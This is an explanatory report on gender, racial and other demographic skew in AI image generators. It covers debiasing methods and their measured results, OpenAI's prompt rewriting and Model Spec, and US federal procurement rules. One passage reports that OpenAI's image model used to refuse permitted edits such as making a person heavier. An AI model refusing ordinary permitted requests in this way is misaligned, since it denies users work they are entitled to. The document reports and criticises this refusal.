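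The encoder receives the inclusive form as the feminine form plus a star, a symbol that is probably rare in the training captions. Adding the star therefore changed some images from men to women but seldom the reverse. Overall, it reduced the bias slightly more than the indirect descriptions did. But it shifts images only toward women, which might help with lawyers but would do nothing for an occupation that the model already draws as female.

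Explicitly gendered words worked far better than neutral phrasing. When the prompt used a feminine noun, the models drew almost only women, even in occupations they normally drew as male. They could draw a female firefighter, but didn't when the prompt left the gender open. At least in portraits of one person, a rule should specify gender rather than rely on neutral wording.

In the same experiment, when a model had not learned a language properly, its gender scores were close to an even split, but its pictures often had little to do with the prompt. An audit that counted only men and women would have ranked these failures among the best results. Friedrich and colleagues didn't run the benchmark on DALL·E 3 or Imagen 3, which would have cost more than $30,000, so the figures describe open models only.

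### Fixing gender can skew age

Even applying an attribute to the right person can upset the balance of another attribute. Suppose a model draws half of its male musicians and all of its female musicians as young. If 90% of the musicians are men, 55% of all the musicians are young. A rule that raises the share of women to half also raises the share of young musicians to 75%, even though it contains no instruction about age.

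Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, found a case like this in FLUX's pictures of musicians, where more variety in gender skewed the ages. They estimate such side effects by writing prompts that name each value of one attribute, pooling the pictures in equal numbers, and checking the others:

side effect on age = age bias before − age bias after balancing gender

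A negative result means that age has become more skewed. In one test on athletes, balancing ethnicity worsened the gender score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the South Asian athletes were mostly men. A side effect can also be welcome, as when varying the clothes of librarians in Stable Diffusion 3.5 also varied their expressions, because informally dressed librarians looked happier.

Shukla and colleagues measured how often correcting one bias worsens others by applying an existing debiasing method, ITI-GEN, to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Across 26 occupations, they corrected eight attributes one at a time, including disability, body type and clothing. The corrected attribute usually improved, but others got worse in over 29% of cases. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old model and ITI-GEN isn't a written rule, so the rate may differ for newer models and written rules. The estimates from prompts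 are more relevant to written rules. They correlated fairly well (0.65) with the effects of actual corrections, so a developer could use them to check for side effects before introducing a rule.

The rule could also state the age, but every extra descriptor multiplies the combinations to balance and is another word that can leak.

### The same man many times

A set of images can match its target distribution and still show little variety within each group. AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL depicted nearly all Middle Eastern men as bearded, brown-skinned and in traditional dress. If a rule adds "Middle Eastern" to one prompt in six, a count by race will match the one-in-six target, but most of the Middle Eastern men will look alike. The usual measures of balance can't detect this because they compare groups and don't measure variation within them.

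Adding details to the prompt, such as a clean-shaven face and a suit, might make the men look less alike. Someone has to choose those details, though, and the evidence on snow and chalets suggests that a language model may choose typical ones. Stable Diffusion XL dates from 2023, so newer models may draw more varied faces.

### Attributes that rules leave out

Demographic attributes that a system-level instruction omits stay at the image model's default. ChatGPT's December 2023 instruction named descent and gender, and OpenAI's bias tests for DALL·E 3 measured only race and gender.

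A rule that varies people's descent could still leave them all with the same body type. OpenAI acknowledged that DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who fit conventional ideals of beauty. Its examples include a picture from the caption "Three women as they ascend stairs", which doesn't describe the women's bodies.

Disability is harder to control through wording, because naming a disability in the prompt may not produce an accurate picture of it. DALL·E 3 often showed blindness and deafness by covering people's eyes or ears. If a developer added "blind" to a small share of prompts, disabled people would appear more often, but the images might not show how most blind people look.

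An attribute that a rule omits, such as class, can determine one that it covers, such as race. When AlDahoul and colleagues used the word "poor" in prompts for Stable Diffusion XL, most of the pictures showed Black people, while "winner" and "intelligent" produced mostly white people. Their GPT-4 rule applies only to professions and influencers, so it would leave the prompt "a poor person" unchanged, and the model's association between poverty and Black people would determine the race shown.

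These systems rarely represent people with more than one ethnic background. The programs draw one label per person from a fixed list, and the classifiers assign one label per face. In the family picnic that DALL·E 3's rewriter described, none of the three children had the descent of both parents. A developer could add "of Japanese and Nigerian descent" to the list, but a standard classifier would still assign the person to a single group, so the audit couldn't show whether the addition had worked.

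## Do learned prompts and changes to the model work better?

A developer can also reduce bias without a written rule, by changing the numbers that the text encoder produces, steering the image as it forms, or retraining the model. These methods can control some attributes that are hard to put into words, but a broad comparison from 2025 found that naming a group in the prompt worked better for gender and race.

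### Learning a prompt from pictures

In *ITI-GEN*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for "a headshot of a person", and 92% of the people in the pictures had no eyeglasses. When they tried to balance the pictures by using prompts for people with and without eyeglasses, 88% of the people wore them. If half the prompts asked for eyeglasses and all of those worked, about three-quarters of the people who should have had none wore them. Captions seldom mention what a picture leaves out, so the word "eyeglasses" probably makes the model draw eyeglasses even after "without".

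ITI-GEN replaces the phrase with numbers learned from examples:

1. The developer collects about 25 pictures of people with eyeglasses and 25 of people without.
2. CLIP, which can encode pictures as well as text, encodes them all, and the software averages each set.
3. The software adds three artificial words to the prompt for each category. They are only lists of numbers and spell nothing.
4. Training adjusts these numbers until the difference between the two prompts points the same way as the difference between the two sets of pictures. A penalty keeps both prompts close to the original meaning.
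5. For each new picture, a program picks a category and attaches its artificial words.

Training on differences matters because a prompt that matched the pictures themselves would also capture their backgrounds and lighting. Training takes about five minutes per attribute on one graphics processor and leaves the image model unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from an even split, which is 0 for a perfect balance and 0.69 if only one of two categories appears. These are averages over five prompts:

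| Attribute | No change | Category named in words | ITI-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.343 | 0.00001 | 0.000002 |
| Pale skin | 0.308 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Youth | 0.578 | 0.027 | 0.0002 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.375 | 0.371 | 0.0002 |
| Moustache | 0.111 | 0.241 | 0.0005 |

Prompts in ordinary words already balanced gender almost perfectly. They failed mainly when half of them had to describe people without something, such as eyeglasses. A developer can often avoid this by not mentioning the attribute in that half. If half the prompts asked for eyeglasses and the rest didn't mention them, about 46% of the people would have none. ITI-GEN has a clearer advantage for finely graded attributes. It learned six levels of skin tone from pictures of computer-generated faces, and few writers could describe that many precisely.

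The reference pictures can bring in other traits, however. Zhang and colleagues noticed that clothing style sometimes changed along with skin tone. They reported that ITI-GEN's image quality was better than Stable Diffusion's, but *FairQueue* (2024) found that ITI-GEN degraded quality because the learned words distorted the model's attention to the prompt in the early denoising steps.

### Steering the picture while it forms

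Fair Diffusion, a method from 2023, leaves the prompt alone and intervenes at every denoising step. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, describe how it would handle "firefighter":

1. A lookup table recognises the word and supplies a pair of instructions, "female person" and "male person".
2. A random draw decides which instruction to promote and which to suppress.
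3. At each step, the image model predicts the noise with the user's prompt, without it, and with each instruction.
4. The software combines these predictions, which moves the picture towards one gender and away from the other.

The odds in the second step set the target distribution, so a developer who wants a 70/30 split can enter those odds. With even odds, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues made 250 pictures for each of about 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The median share of women was between 46% and 54%, both for occupations shown as mostly female in the training data and for those shown as mostly male. Some occupations remained well outside that range, including "dishwasher", for which the model often generated pictures of the machine.

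Fair Diffusion usually preserves the composition of the picture, whereas adding "female" to a prompt can change the whole scene. But the method depends on what the model has learned, and instructions that used the term "non-binary" gave unreliable results. It is also slower because it makes extra predictions. *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which 100 pictures took 424 seconds with plain Stable Diffusion and 1,463 seconds with Fair Diffusion.

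### Moving the encoding to neutral ground

Li and colleagues' own method, Fair Mapping, took only 434 seconds because it changes the encoding once, before denoising starts. It works on the idea that the encoding of "a doctor" lies closer to "a male doctor" than to "a female doctor":

1. The developer encodes each occupation with and without group words.
2. Training fits a small network of linear layers that moves the neutral encoding until it is equally far from every group's version. A second term limits how far any encoding moves.
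3. When a user sends a prompt, a detector checks whether it already names a group. If it does, the encoding skips the network.
4. Otherwise the network adjusts the encoding and passes it to the image model.

Training took 50 minutes for 150 occupations. The average gender bias fell from 0.447 to 0.363 on a scale where 0.5 means only one gender appears. That is like going from a 95/5 split to 86/14, so most of the skew remained. The reported gain for race was larger, but it is hard to trust because Stable Diffusion's starting score was 0.465, and the published formula gives at most 0.433 with four racial groups.

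The small gain for gender makes sense because Fair Mapping, like FairPro, reduces bias in the encoding without choosing a gender for each picture. An encoding halfway between two groups need not produce each of them half the time. When Fair Mapping corrected gender, human raters' scores for how well pictures of occupations matched the prompt also fell from 3.7 to 3.1, although the raters found the pictures slightly more realistic.

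FairImagen, which Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) introduced in *FairImagen*, removes group information from the encoding and then puts a random amount back:

1. The software encodes a small set of prompts that name groups, such as "a lady playing computer".
2. It finds the directions in which the groups' encodings differ, and builds a projection, a mathematical filter that removes those directions and keeps as much of the rest as possible.
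3. It applies the filter to the encoding of the user's prompt.
4. It adds noise, a random push along a group's direction. The size of the push comes from the real prompts in the first step.
5. The image model draws the picture from the result.

The fourth step can be written as

new encoding = filtered encoding + ε × δ × group direction

where δ is the randomly drawn size and ε is a strength that the developer sets. The noise appears to do much of the work. On a fairness scale from 0 to 1, the filter scored 0.46 for gender with this noise and only 0.17 with noise in arbitrary directions. So FairImagen also depends on something close to a random draw of gender, much like a program that writes "male" or "female" into the prompt.

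Stronger noise balances the demographic groups more evenly but lowers image quality and alignment. When Fu and colleagues corrected gender and race together in pictures of chief executives, the backgrounds and styles also became inconsistent.

### A direct comparison with words

Fu and colleagues compared these approaches on Stable Diffusion 3, with 100 occupations and 12 pictures of each. A fairness score of 1 means that all groups appear equally often, and 0 means that only one appears. The last two columns come from the gender test:

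| Method | Gender | Race | Age | Match to prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| General request, such as "Please avoid gender bias" | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Group named in the prompt | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| FairQueue | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| FairImagen | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

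For gender, the scores are equivalent to a 92/8 split without either method, 72/28 with FairImagen, and 63/37 when the group is named in the prompt. Naming the group also gave better image quality than FairImagen and almost the same match to the prompt.

Fu and colleagues treat naming demographic groups in the prompt as an upper bound rather than a competing method, because someone has to design a prompt for every image. This objection is weak, since FairT2I automates that step. Age is an exception to the upper bound, because naming an age group barely improved the original score, while FairImagen more than doubled it. Stable Diffusion 3 may therefore respond only weakly to words for age.

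ITI-GEN did far worse in this test than in the original 2023 study. That study used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the learned words may not suit a newer model with different text encoders. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival's method well. Still, a developer shouldn't expect the near-perfect balance reported in 2023 on a current model.

Older methods that edit the encoding or the denoising process have also transferred poorly. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, rebuilt two of them for FLUX.1-dev. One, Concept Algebra, raised the gender entropy of mechanics from 0.08 to 0.91 but lowered that of flight attendants from 0.41 to 0.24. The paper's own method, which adds a demographic direction to the encoding, reached 0.99 for both and kept the occupations nearly as recognisable. But the strength needed varied by occupation. Pictures of carpenters switched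 gender at about 0.75 and pictures of nurses at about 1.5. Above 3, the people stopped looking like members of their occupation.

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) instead keeps adjusting the encoding during denoising, using CLIP's feedback on the partly generated image. It reports fairer results than earlier training-free methods on Stable Diffusion, with competitive image quality.

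### Retraining on synthetic pictures

In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) at the video-generation company Runway tried to change whom a model depicts by default. They combined 57 ethnicities, 170 professions, three genders and other details into about 89,000 prompts, had Stable Diffusion XL generate an image for each, and fine-tuned two models on the results. The training captions named each person's ethnicity and gender for one model but not for the other. The test prompts never mentioned ethnicity or gender.

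| Model | Women | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 31% | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| Fine-tuned, groups named | 47% | 57% | 12% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned, groups not named | 61% | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, original | 32% | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Fine-tuned, groups named | 31% | 85% | 2% | 14% |
| Fine-tuned, groups not named | 38% | 74% | 14% | 12% |

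Runway reported that, in the older model, the number of women per man rose from 0.45 to 0.89, a 97.7% improvement, and the number of dark-skinned people per light-skinned person rose from 0.22 to 0.55, a 150% improvement. Stable Diffusion XL changed much less. Without group words in the captions, the older model overshot to 61% women. The skin-tone figures are uncertain because the program that labelled skin tone agreed with human labels only 63.4% of the time.

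Fine-tuning did not reduce image quality. When prompts did not name a group, raters preferred the faces from the fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 64.1% of comparisons, and its alignment score hardly changed. However, the synthetic training images could pass on stereotypes of their own, since one of the two clothing options in Runway's prompts was "wearing ethnic clothes".

### What can an outside developer use?

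| Method | Control over proportions | Extra cost | Can a person read the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute drawn by a program and written into the prompt | Any odds or quota | Almost none | Yes |
| ITI-GEN | Any odds | Minutes of training per attribute | No |
| Fair Diffusion | Any odds | About 3.5 times the generation time | Yes, the instructions are words |
| Fair Mapping | None beyond moving towards balance | 50 minutes of training | No |
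| FairImagen | Indirect, through the noise | A small set of labelled prompts | No |
| Fine-tuning | Indirect, through the training pictures | Thousands of pictures and retraining | Only the training prompts |

A developer who reaches a model through a text-only API can use only the first method. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other four methods leave the image model's weights alone but need a copy that the developer can run and modify, because a text-only API doesn't accept a custom encoding or an extra denoising instruction. Fu and colleagues list methods like theirs as compatible with black-box models, but those methods don't work through a text-only API. The owner of a closed model could use any of the methods, and OpenAI plans to make its own changes in post-training, the stage after a model's main training.

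Outside developers can still write more elaborate rules. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) looks up relevant stereotypes and cultural facts in a database of about 1,200 entries, has GPT-4o rewrite the prompt, and repeats this until GPT-4o rates the result as fair enough and a similarity check confirms that the meaning has been kept. Its results on current models were mixed. One measure, the effective number of racial groups, is the number of equally common groups that would give the same variety. It rose from 1.56 to 2.82 for a Qwen model but fell from 3.55 to 3.28 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 3.97 to 3.52 for GPT-Image-1. The published figures for GPT-5-image are identical to those for GPT-Image-1, so one set is probably a copying error.

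### Knowing when to leave a prompt alone

ITI-GEN and Runway's fine-tuning have no step for checking whether a prompt needs correcting. Fair Diffusion's lookup table could trigger a correction for "a female firefighter" if it matched only the occupation. Fair Mapping's detector is meant to prevent this, but checking for group words would not prevent a correction to "a founding father of the United States".

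FairImagen seems to handle historically male roles better than prompts that name groups. When Fu and colleagues tested "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith", FairImagen's pictures still showed mostly men, while the prompts that named groups added women. They conclude that FairImagen respects justified gender associations. But FairImagen has no information about history. It probably left the popes male because the model's association was too strong for FairImagen's filter and noise to overcome, and an equally strong stereotype about mechanics would also survive. The comparison also put prompting at a disadvantage, because the prompts named groups unconditionally, and a conditional rule would have left the Pope male.

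Any of these methods could be combined with a language model that first decides which attributes are open to variation. But in the *Beyond Overcorrection* test, writing the language model's choices into the prompt worked better than steering the image towards them.

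## Who sets the default today, and what are users told?

OpenAI corrected demographic skew in DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 by adding words to users' prompts. In 2025 it announced plans to correct the skew in its newer models through training. Its system cards for the image models it launched in April and September 2026 give no figures on gender or ethnicity, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the plan worked.

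### From written rules to training examples

When OpenAI published its figures for 4o in March 2025, it acknowledged that the model's pictures still over-represented men. OpenAI planned to add "more diverse examples" to the model's post-training "in the coming months", but did not describe them. These examples might pair "a doctor" with pictures of many different doctors, and "a founding father" only with pictures of white men, so that the model learns when to vary the people it depicts.

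A default trained into the model needs no extra step before each picture, and it adds no words to the prompt that could end up on a sign in the picture, as DALL·E 2's did. But nobody can read it as they could a written instruction such as the December 2023 rule, which Leben could obtain from ChatGPT and OpenAI could delete within weeks. To learn how training has changed the pictures for "a doctor", even OpenAI has to generate many of them and count how often each demographic group appears. The effect of training is also hard to predict. Runway's fine-tuning, for example, changed one model far more than the other.

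OpenAI said in 2025 that it would track its progress on gender with two measures, entropy and the share of prompts that produce both men and women. Neither measure appears in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, or its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September. Both cards instead report tests of whether people can obtain prohibited images. For Images 2.5, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce sexual, hateful, violent and other prohibited images, and an unsafe image got through for 1.09% of them with one version and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. A generator that drew every doctor as a white man could score just as well on these tests, because no single image of a white male doctor breaks a policy.

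OpenAI may still measure skew, and its models may have a diversity rule, despite the missing figures. Outside audits, such as those of GPT Image 1.5 by Balestri and GPT Image 2 by Dai and colleagues, provide some of the missing information, but they used different prompts from OpenAI's 2025 test, so they can't show whether the newer models improved on 4o. They also date quickly, as OpenAI has already released a newer model, GPT-Image-2.6.

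Newer systems also do more with the prompt before drawing. Images 2.0 has a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt first. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes a setting for how much the model plans before rendering, which is "high" unless the developer changes it. The model could decide a doctor's gender during this planning, well before it starts drawing. Planning could also help with variety, because thinking mode can make several images from one prompt, which lets the model plan four doctors together and make them differ.

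### What can developers and users see?

OpenAI still uses a language model to revise prompts. According to its guide to the Responses API's image tool, the main model, such as GPT-5.5, automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance" and returns the new text in the "revised_prompt" field. OpenAI's *Images*, the reference page for its separate image API, lists the same field as optional.

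A developer can use the field to find out where a skew comes from. Suppose the developer requests "a doctor" 100 times and gets these results:

| Revised prompt | Requests | Women in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Names a woman | 30 | 30 |
| Names a man | 30 | 0 |
| Leaves gender open | 40 | 4 |

Only 34 of the 100 doctors are women, although the language model named women and men equally often. The skew comes from the 40 prompts that left gender unspecified, so the image model determined it. The developer should therefore have the language model state a gender every time. If the language model had written "man" in 55 of the 60 prompts that named a gender, the developer would need to correct that imbalance first.

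The field shows only what changed in one request, not the instruction behind the change. If the revised prompt still has just "a doctor", it doesn't indicate what the image model will draw.

People who use ChatGPT may see less than that. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) explained that users normally see both sides of the conversation but only sometimes see what the assistant and its tools send each other. An image generator can be one of those tools, so users may not see the prompt it receives. They may also be unaware of instructions from OpenAI or from the developer of the app they are using, and that developer may not know what OpenAI's system messages contain.

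| Where a default can come from | Who controls it | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The model's maker | The pictures and any published figures |
| System messages | The model's maker | Whatever the maker discloses |
| Instructions in an app | The app's developer | Whatever the developer discloses |
| Prompt rewriting | The maker or the developer | The revised prompt, if an API returns it |

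### What can users change?

The simplest way to override a default is to state the attribute in the prompt. In 2025, OpenAI also pointed users to ChatGPT's personalisation settings. A teacher who makes many worksheets could save a standing request to vary the age and gender of people shown at work, instead of repeating it for each picture.

OpenAI has also removed some obstacles for users who explicitly specify a person's appearance. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the model used to refuse requests such as making a person heavier or making someone's eyes look more Asian. Jang thought these refusals wrongly implied that the attributes were offensive. The policy for 4o's image generation was meant to be more permissive.

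An explicit request can still fail, as when Qwen-Image produced a man when asked for a "woman mover". According to Popular AI, a community expert who answered the 2025 complaint about Adobe Firefly reported similar experiences and suggested describing ethnicity in more detail. That advice is sensible for one picture but tedious to follow for 50.

Users also have less authority than the app's developer. The October 2025 Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. If a schoolbook publisher's app requires every group of scientists to include men and women, a user who asks for three male scientists may not get them and would then have to use another tool.

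### Guessing what the user meant

A request for "a doctor" doesn't specify what the user would accept. Under the October 2025 Spec, when the user's intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. But it should avoid trivial questions and assume that users have the preferences of an average, reasonable person.

Asking every user to specify the doctor's gender and ethnicity would probably count as trivial. Stating the assumption would be less of a nuisance. The assistant could include a sentence with the picture saying it chose a woman in her forties and can change that. The user would then know that the system made a choice, which isn't clear from the picture alone.

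OpenAI published a later version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that the new Spec has a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what a user wants.

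The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's new Model Spec with an earlier version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). In his summary, the new guidance is that the model should adjust to a user's context and history without overgeneralising from them or overriding the details of a request. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possibilities where it can.

This guidance is reasonable for images. If a user has been writing leaflets for a clinic in Lagos, a request for "a doctor" probably calls for a Nigerian doctor. But one earlier request for a male nurse shouldn't make every later nurse male. If nothing in the conversation indicates which doctor to show, the model could offer several different ones.

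But general guidance doesn't specify how often a portrait of a doctor should show a woman when the system knows nothing about the user. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. An unspecified doctor is a hard case because several answers are defensible and a single portrait can show only one.

Using context can also make the default harder to notice. Mowshowitz reports that the model should use what it knows about a user "silently or naturally" when possible. That is pleasant in conversation, but two users who type the same words may then get pictures of different doctors without learning why. OpenAI's eventual goal of matching pictures to the user's location would have the same effect. If the system put the location in the prompt as words, the pictures might also include the snow and chalets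 that Urman and colleagues found in Swiss scenes.

In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI committed to further transparency when it adapts its models' behaviour "in significant ways", for example through system messages. The commitment covers OpenAI's own consumer products, including ChatGPT, and is one of the "red-line principles" that, according to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 update left unchanged. OpenAI decides which changes are significant, though a hidden instruction that altered the ethnicity of people in millions of pictures would seem to qualify.

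### US rules on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets conditions for the AI the US government buys. Its first example is an unnamed AI model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. The order attributes this to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. Google had said that its tuning lacked exceptions.

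Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking: the model should answer factual requests truthfully and put historical accuracy first.
- Ideological neutrality: the model should not manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developer should not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

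The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called DEI the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

Although the order uses popes and Vikings as an example, its two principles apply directly only to models that generate "natural-language responses". It left other models to later guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) directs agencies to use that guidance for image generators "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request. An agency that buys a simple image generator therefore has considerable discretion.

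It has less if the product includes a language model that rewrites prompts. Vought requires agencies to ask for information about language models built into other software they buy. That requirement would cover the language model that applied the diversity rule in DALL·E 3.

Agencies must request at least four things from the seller of a language model: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. They can ask for more if they need it, including system prompts, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller made. OpenAI's 2026 cards might meet the minimum even though they have no demographic figures, so an agency that wanted those would have to ask separately. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where they can.

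It is less clear whether disclosing a diversity rule makes it acceptable. Under the order, a company can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The separate ban on manipulating responses in favour of a dogma has no written exception for disclosed rules. Vought's budget office memo leaves "such as DEI" out of its version of that ban, but the memo doesn't amend the executive order.

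The two principles can also conflict. In Stable Diffusion 2.1's images, women made up a far smaller share of teachers than they do in US schools. A rule that raised their share to the real figure would make the images more accurate, but it might also count as manipulation because it would change how often women appear. Neither the order nor the memo resolves such a case. A rule requiring equal shares of every ethnic group would be harder to defend on grounds of accuracy.

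If an agency cancels a contract because the seller broke these terms and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the seller must pay to have the system removed. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages their operators to follow the rules where feasible. For models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, Vought recommends checks but does not require the contract terms.

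Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy put the memo into effect there in May through *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists the same date. The executive order has no expiry date.

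The rules don't apply to sales to the public, and the order calls for restraint in regulating AI in the private market. A company could keep one default for federal customers and another for everyone else. But maintaining two versions costs money, so some companies may prefer a single default that meets the federal rules.

### Who should choose the doctor?

The argument for correcting the skew without being asked is about scale. Each user sees only a few pictures, so hardly anyone notices that the system almost always draws the same kind of doctor. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* describes an experiment by a practitioner building a tool to illustrate job adverts, in which ChatGPT's typical surgeon was a white man in his early 50s. The writer worries that such defaults are spreading into hiring tools, marketing and training materials. OpenAI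 accepted part of this argument in 2025, when it aimed for "a relevant range of possibilities" instead of only the most common demographics.

A company that corrects the skew has to choose a target, and Conitzer and Leben's comparison of targets shows that reasonable people disagree about which to use. The company makes this choice for a very large number of users who never elected it. This objection to correcting the skew has less force in extreme cases, where every plausible target calls for a correction in the same direction.

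Popular AI takes the opposite view, that a system should follow the user's description and not change who appears in the image. When a description is clear, unrequested changes waste the user's time. The DALL·E 2 user with the storyboard planned to build gender and ethnicity into a separate prompt-writing tool just to keep the characters consistent. Jang's principle that AI company employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create is similar, although Jang was writing about permitted content, not demographic defaults.

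This view is convincing for the prompt "a white male nurse" but much weaker for "a doctor". If the software adds nothing to "a doctor", the image model's own default determines who appears. Popular AI itself lists the model's learned defaults among the things that can change a picture. A promise to add nothing therefore protects what the user has specified, but leaves everything else to the training data instead of a written rule.

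Another position is that companies may set a default as long as they publish it. The US order is partly consistent with this, since it lets sellers meet its transparency requirement through disclosure. OpenAI gives a similar reason for having a Model Spec in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which calls for "a clear public framework" for how AI systems should behave. Publishing a default lets researchers test whether a product does what its maker intended, and designers who dislike the default can plan around it.

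Most users will never read such a document, and publishing a lopsided default doesn't make it fair. The move towards training also makes defaults harder to publish. A company can print a written rule in full, but to describe a trained default it has to report who appears in many pictures generated from specified prompts. OpenAI did that in March 2025, and its 2026 cards would need similar tables for the default to count as published.

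Nizam and Davis would let users choose the target. That suits a tool for designers, who may want workforce shares for a news report and equal shares for a careers poster. The company also wouldn't have to find one mix that suits every country. But many people keep the default settings, so the company's choice would still determine most of the pictures. The person who chooses is also often not the person affected. If an employer picks a setting that shows only young men, the women who see the job advert have no say.
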